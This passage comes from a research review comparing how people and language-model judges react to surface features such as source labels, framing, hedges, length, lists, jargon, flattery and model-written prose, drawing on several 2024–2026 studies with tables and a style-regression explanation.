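| People, "AI" | 3.84 | 2.53 | 1.31 |
| People, "AI with human assistance" | 3.84 | 2.59 | 1.25 |
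| People, "human" | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| People, "human with AI assistance" | 3.84 | 3.37 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

People were more lenient towards flawed comments when a label named a human as the main author. The "AI" label barely changed their ratings compared with no label. Without a label, the gap between people's ratings of sound and flawed comments was larger than that of any of the three models, but with a human label it was smaller than all three. A researcher could therefore conclude that people judge arguments better or worse than these models, depending on the label. The size of the gap also reflects how widely a judge uses the scale, so the ranking is approximate.

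People who saw a human label finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, so they may have read less critically, but they were no less confident in their ratings. All the comments were written by humans with AI assistance, so one of the two labels that misled people most was accurate.

Labels had a small overall effect on the models' ratings, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. More importantly, labels reduced people's ability to separate sound comments from flawed ones but did not reduce the models' ability to do so. Instructing the models to reason step by step, or to act as an expert, did not change the pattern.

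The set-up might have affected the comparison, because a model rated every comment separately, while a person saw the same label 32 times in a row and may have formed a general impression of the source. The result covers only short comments and logical fallacies. Nahar and colleagues note that earlier work found label effects in models asked about trust, so models' answers may be steady across labels only on some tasks.

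Even without labels, people and models had trouble with different comments. People were more lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while the models were more lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. This is evidence against the idea that a format that helps people judge a particular comment will also help models judge it.

### Framing a claim

A claim's wording can also suggest a source without a label. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) had a language model rewrite factual claims in five styles. For example, a claim that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas could begin "It is widely acknowledged that" or credit "a widely recognized authority". The other three styles were emotional, sensationalist and prestigious. A second model checked that each new version made the same claim.

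People gave 2,400 verdicts, half of them on false claims. Framing affected how often they accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but had no reliable effect for true claims (p = 0.23). The first result is weak because it would not remain significant after correcting for two tests.

People who said they knew the topic well were worse at rejecting false claims. With the original wording, they accepted 66% of the false claims, compared with 52% for people who said they knew little about the topic. They also accepted the emotional and prestigious versions more often than chance, but the same was true of the original versions, so those tests don't show that the framing was responsible.

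The rewriting sometimes changed the content. The emotional version of the example gives the guitarist's birthplace as Texas and leaves out Dallas. If a false claim named the wrong city in the right state, a rewrite like this could make it true, and a judge would then be right to accept it.

The researchers also tested framing on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned to check claims. On average, the model gave false claims a 62% probability of being true when they appealed to consensus, 53% in the original wording and 43% in the sensationalist style. People who knew little about the topic accepted the consensus versions least often, at 44%, although framing had no reliable effect in that group. The human and model tests did not use matched claims, so the contrast is only a reason to compare people and models directly.

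### Are stronger judges harder to sway?

Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable models are less sensitive to hedges. Within the Llama family, hedges switched 47% of the 8B model's verdicts on GPT-4's right answers, compared with 4% of the 70B model's.

OpenAI's models follow the trend less closely. On the same answers, hedges switched 9% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts, 3% of GPT-4-Turbo's and 20% of the newer GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o was the steadiest of the five when choosing between a hedged right response and a plain wrong one, switching 5.6% of its verdicts. How well a judge does on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict how hedges will affect it on another. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, was almost unaffected when judging Datta and Baitalik's single answers, so the phrasing of the hedge and the difficulty of the question may matter as much as the model.

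How readily a model accepts claims in general doesn't follow its size either. De Lima and colleagues found that acceptance rates before any fine-tuning ranged from 25% for Qwen2.5-14B to 88% for Mistral-7B. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 62% of claims and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B accepted 66%. People accepted 63% in their own test.

Having judges reason before they give a verdict has not clearly solved the problem. Lee and colleagues tried several ways of prompting the judges. Some made the judges steadier, but none removed the effect of hedges. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning also made little difference to the effect of source labels, but that effect was already small.

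The evidence about recent models is uneven. Nahar and colleagues tested three models from 2025, and all were fairly steady across labels. The results on length and hedging come from models released in 2024 or earlier. The closest test of 2026 models is Cai and colleagues' experiment with added explanations. Its results were mixed, and they may not extend to tone or length because an explanation adds content as well as polish.

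Stronger judges should depend less on surface features when they can work out the right answer themselves, but they may still favor those features when both answers seem equally good. GPT-4o-mini judged 99.8% of single answers correctly and still chose the confident answer in almost every tie. Greater ability would make such ties rarer on easy questions, but a weak judge overseeing a stronger system will often be unable to tell which answer is better.

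### Surface features compared

| Feature | Effect on people | Effect on models | Direct comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer arguments in a debate | No large change in accuracy when both sides wrote more (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo favoured debaters that wrote more (Khan and colleagues) | No, the tests differed |
| Longer explanations | More confidence, no better at telling right from wrong (Steyvers and colleagues) | Not tested | No |
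| References and attractive presentation | Some bias (Datta and Baitalik, on earlier work) | Some bias, with substantial vulnerability (Datta and Baitalik, on earlier work) | Both tested in one study |
| Hedges, with a reference answer | No measurable change, nine people (Lee and colleagues) | From no change to a 26-point loss of accuracy (Lee and colleagues); almost none with mild hedges (Datta and Baitalik) | Yes, for Lee and colleagues' answers |
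| Hedges, choosing between two answers | Not tested | Preference for the answer without a hedge, strongest when both are right (Lee and colleagues; Datta and Baitalik) | No |
| Confident wording, without a reference answer | Much more confidence in the answer (Steyvers and colleagues) | Not tested on single answers | No |
| Uncertainty in social media posts | Linked to lower perceived polarisation (Donkers and Ziegler) | No such link (Donkers and Ziegler) | Yes, but not about correctness |
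| Label naming a human as main author | Flawed comments rated almost a point higher (Nahar and colleagues) | Little change (Nahar and colleagues) | Yes |
| Framing of a factual claim | Weak evidence of an effect on false claims (De Lima and colleagues) | Acceptance of false claims varied by framing in one fine-tuned model (De Lima and colleagues) | No |

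## Ratings and preferences that people and models gave to the same texts

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed people a short and a long version of the same answer. People preferred the long one in 34% of cases, while reward models trained on preference data scored it higher in 60%. But when people vote between ordinary answers on Chatbot Arena, longer answers tend to win. The most likely explanation is that extra length in an ordinary answer often adds content, while the long versions in the study mostly added padding.

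Records of ordinary use offer many realistic judgments. Arena, as the site is now called, has collected more than 5 million votes on unaltered answers to its users' own questions. But such records rarely include a reference answer, so they can't be used to measure how much a format improves judges' accuracy. Surface features such as length are also hard to separate from quality, because an answer that covers every step is longer than one that skips half of them.

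### Estimating a style effect

The usual method is a regression that predicts each vote from the strengths of the two models and the differences in style between their answers:

P(A wins) = σ(a − b + g·L + h·M), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, L is how much longer A's answer is, and M is how much more formatting, such as lists and headings, it has. The regression finds the values that best fit the votes. If g is 0.25 and L is measured in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other wins 56% of votes when the models are equally strong and the formatting is the same.

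That 56% may still reflect real quality. Suppose voters reward thoroughness, which the regression leaves out. Then, roughly,

estimated g = effect of length itself + (effect of thoroughness × extra thoroughness per unit of length).

If the values were 0.05, 0.5 and 0.4 (invented for illustration), the estimate would be 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, and four-fifths of the apparent style effect would be a preference for better answers. The strength terms don't correct this, because they capture how good a model is on average, not why one of its answers is better than another.

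Fitting the same regression to the choices people and a model judge made between the same answers helps only if both give thoroughness equal weight. A model that detects missing steps more often than people do will have a higher g, even if length itself affects its choices no more than theirs.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, for differences in length and in the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and the adjustment changed the ranking. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025) added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Arena warns that this analysis is observational and that positive answers may also be better ones. Arena released the code behind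 its leaderboard in February 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking that also adjusts for loading time.

Two studies used this kind of analysis to compare people with models. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used a program to find recurring differences between paired answers, then estimated how each difference affected an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. The effect on win rate of fulfilling a sensitive request instead of refusing it was about 4 percentage points lower when Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers than when people did. Other models were closer to people.

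In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024), Li, Zhou and colleagues analysed the preferences of people and 32 models among answers from real conversations. People were less sensitive to errors, favoured answers that supported their own views and disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits. Advanced models such as GPT-4-Turbo gave more weight to correctness, clarity and harmlessness.

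Human voters dislike answers with admitted limits, possibly because such answers often give less help in ordinary use. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the hedge left the rest of the answer unchanged and participants had a reference answer, which may explain why hedges had no measurable effect on people there.

### Agreement on debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, such as whether to exploit genetic engineering further. Human debating experts gave 152 of the speeches, and older automatic systems produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The researchers gave 23 models nearly the same instructions.

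To compare agreement, the researchers found pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, then replaced one person in each pair with a model. Some models agreed with the remaining person about as well as the replaced person had, and Qwen-72B agreed better. But the stronger models gave lower scores overall. Qwen-72B gave the human speeches about 4 on average, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 model, about 1.5, almost two points below the average score people gave them.

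A model can agree closely with people while scoring lower than they do, because people also disagree with each other. Suppose people's scores for a speech vary around their average with variance s². The expected squared difference between two people's scores is then 2s². If a model always scores d points below the average, its expected squared difference from a person's score is s² + d². By this measure, the model agrees with people more closely than they agree with each other whenever d is smaller than s, for example when s is one point and the model always scores 0.8 points below the average.

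The researchers also compared each model's ranking of the speeches with the ranking by average human score. A constant shift in a model's scores doesn't affect this measure. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the larger Llama-3.1-70B on ranking but better on pairwise agreement, because its scores were spread more like people's. A researcher choosing a model to stand in for human judges could therefore pick either one, depending on the measure.

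Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that averaging 15 people's scores smooths out extremes. That could explain why single speeches rarely get very low human scores, but not a two-point difference in the average for all the GPT-2 speeches. They also suggest that strong models exaggerate the gap between good and bad speeches, which fits the difference better and resembles what *EuroExec* found for executive decisions. Combining the scores of several strong models did not improve the ranking, so the models probably differed from people in many of the same ways.

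In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), experts and models rated the same pairs of programs. A model could reproduce the overall spread of human ratings without predicting how people rated particular pairs. A model that consistently leaned in one direction could also match the human median by chance.

This agreement is about quality, and a speech can be a good opening for either side of a question, including the wrong one. The ratings also cover only opening speeches, so they don't show whether people and models react alike when an opponent exposes an omission. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave people and models deliberately flawed answers, and factual errors counted against an answer less than being too short or ungrammatical did. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures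 of how well a system behaves. Two judges can therefore agree closely on quality and both be poor at finding the right answer.

### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran an experiment with altered texts and analyzed training data. They used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, more technical, vaguer or more flattering. For each feature, people compared 100 pairs of answers, with three votes per pair. Four reward models and three general-purpose models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs.

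The last column of the table comes from 2,500 pairs in the reward models' training data. It shows how often annotators chose the answer with the feature when the other answer lacked it.

| Feature added | People preferred it | Reward models preferred it | Chosen in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | – |
| Lists and structure | About the same as the models | 89.5% | 65.5% |
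| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 54.4% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% | – |

On flattery, the general-purpose models differed most from people. They preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models' preferences were close to people's. Their preferences about lists also matched people's, so model judges do not overvalue every surface feature.

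Across all five features, the reward models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of that reflects disagreement among people. The reported agreement rate implies that only 14 of the 89 length comparisons with a clear majority (about 16%) were unanimous. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, although some of the dissenting votes here may have been for a tie. Other raters might have reversed many of these majorities. The average preference is more certain, with a margin of error of about 10 points, much less than the 26-point gap between people and reward models.

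These results agree with Khan and colleagues' finding that GPT-4-Turbo favoured longer arguments. They fit less well with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations made people more confident. But Steyvers's participants often couldn't check the answer, whereas Bharadwaj's raters were choosing the better reply to a one-sentence question, where padding is only a nuisance.

### Preferences for model-written text

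In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to choose between two presentations of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The table shows how often each kind of judge chose the model-written presentation.

| Item | Text by GPT-4: people | Text by GPT-4: models | Text by GPT-3.5: people | Text by GPT-3.5: models |
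|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, and the researchers call them preliminary. Ties may also have affected the comparison, because *AI-AI Bias* (2024), an earlier version of the study, counted people's "no preference" votes in the total but left out the models' unclear answers. Without the "no preference" votes, people chose GPT-4's version of a paper abstract 65% of the time instead of 60%, and its product descriptions 30% instead of 28%. The gap for papers is therefore uncertain, but the gap for products is too large for ties to explain.

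GPT-4 chose the first film listed 73% of the time. This position bias can hide part of its preference, even though the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

Models could have good reasons for preferring model-written text, such as clearer wording. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) therefore count the models' preference as bias only to the extent that it is stronger than people's. This measure assumes that people recognise good descriptions, which is plausible for product advertisements but less so for abstracts outside their field.

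Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that the texts had no labels, so the models may have been reacting to something other than AI authorship. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the cause could be a familiar prose style. Nahar and colleagues found that author labels hardly changed models' ratings, which supports this reading.

Model judges may show the same preference when rating debate speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues had five of the best-performing judges rate 152 new speeches by GPT-4.1, and all five rated them above the human experts' speeches. The judges included Claude 3.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, so a model's preference for its own output can't fully explain the result. GPT-4.1's speeches were in tidy paragraphs, while the human ones were transcripts of spoken recordings. Nobody collected human ratings of the new speeches,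 so people might have preferred them too.

Such a preference matters most when a model judge compares a person's answer with a model's, or a debater's own prose with a quotation from a human author.

### Do model judges inherit human preferences?

Developers train reward models on people's choices, then often use those reward models to train the chat models that later serve as judges. Human preferences for surface features could pass to model judges this way and become stronger. A reward model scores each answer, and the higher score wins. If it learns to give lists even a small bonus, a list will beat plain prose every time the two answers are otherwise equal. A 65% preference for lists in the training data can thus become a preference of nearly 100% in an experiment that changes only layout.

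Bharadwaj and colleagues think that reward models exaggerate such patterns, but the evidence differs by feature:

- On lists, the models preferred the altered version far more often than the training choices would suggest, but so did people who judged the same altered pairs. The experiment may simply have made layout easier to notice.
- On jargon, the models were closer to the annotators behind their training data than to the new raters. This looks like copying. Jargon may have accompanied real expertise in the training answers, while GPT-4o's rewrites added only the vocabulary.
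- On length, the link with human choices was about the same in the training data as among the new raters, who preferred shorter answers. Copying that link can't explain why the models preferred longer ones.

The researchers also fine-tuned the reward models on up to 1,000 new pairs per feature, in which the answer with the unwanted feature was marked as worse. The models' preference for vague answers fell by 30 points (95% confidence interval 17 to 43), for jargon by 26 (13 to 39) and for length by 15 (1 to 30). Their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. This shows that a modest number of examples can change a judge's preferences, but not that the original training examples caused those preferences.

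Two other results also fit poorly with the idea that models inherit people's preferences through preference training. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* found that models of similar size had similar preferences regardless of how developers had trained them, and that fine-tuning for alignment did not significantly change the preferences of models that had only learned to predict text. Some shared preferences may therefore come from the text itself. The other result is that people mostly chose human-written product advertisements, while models mostly chose model-written ones. A judge that had copied or exaggerated those people's preferences would also have favored the human-written advertisements.
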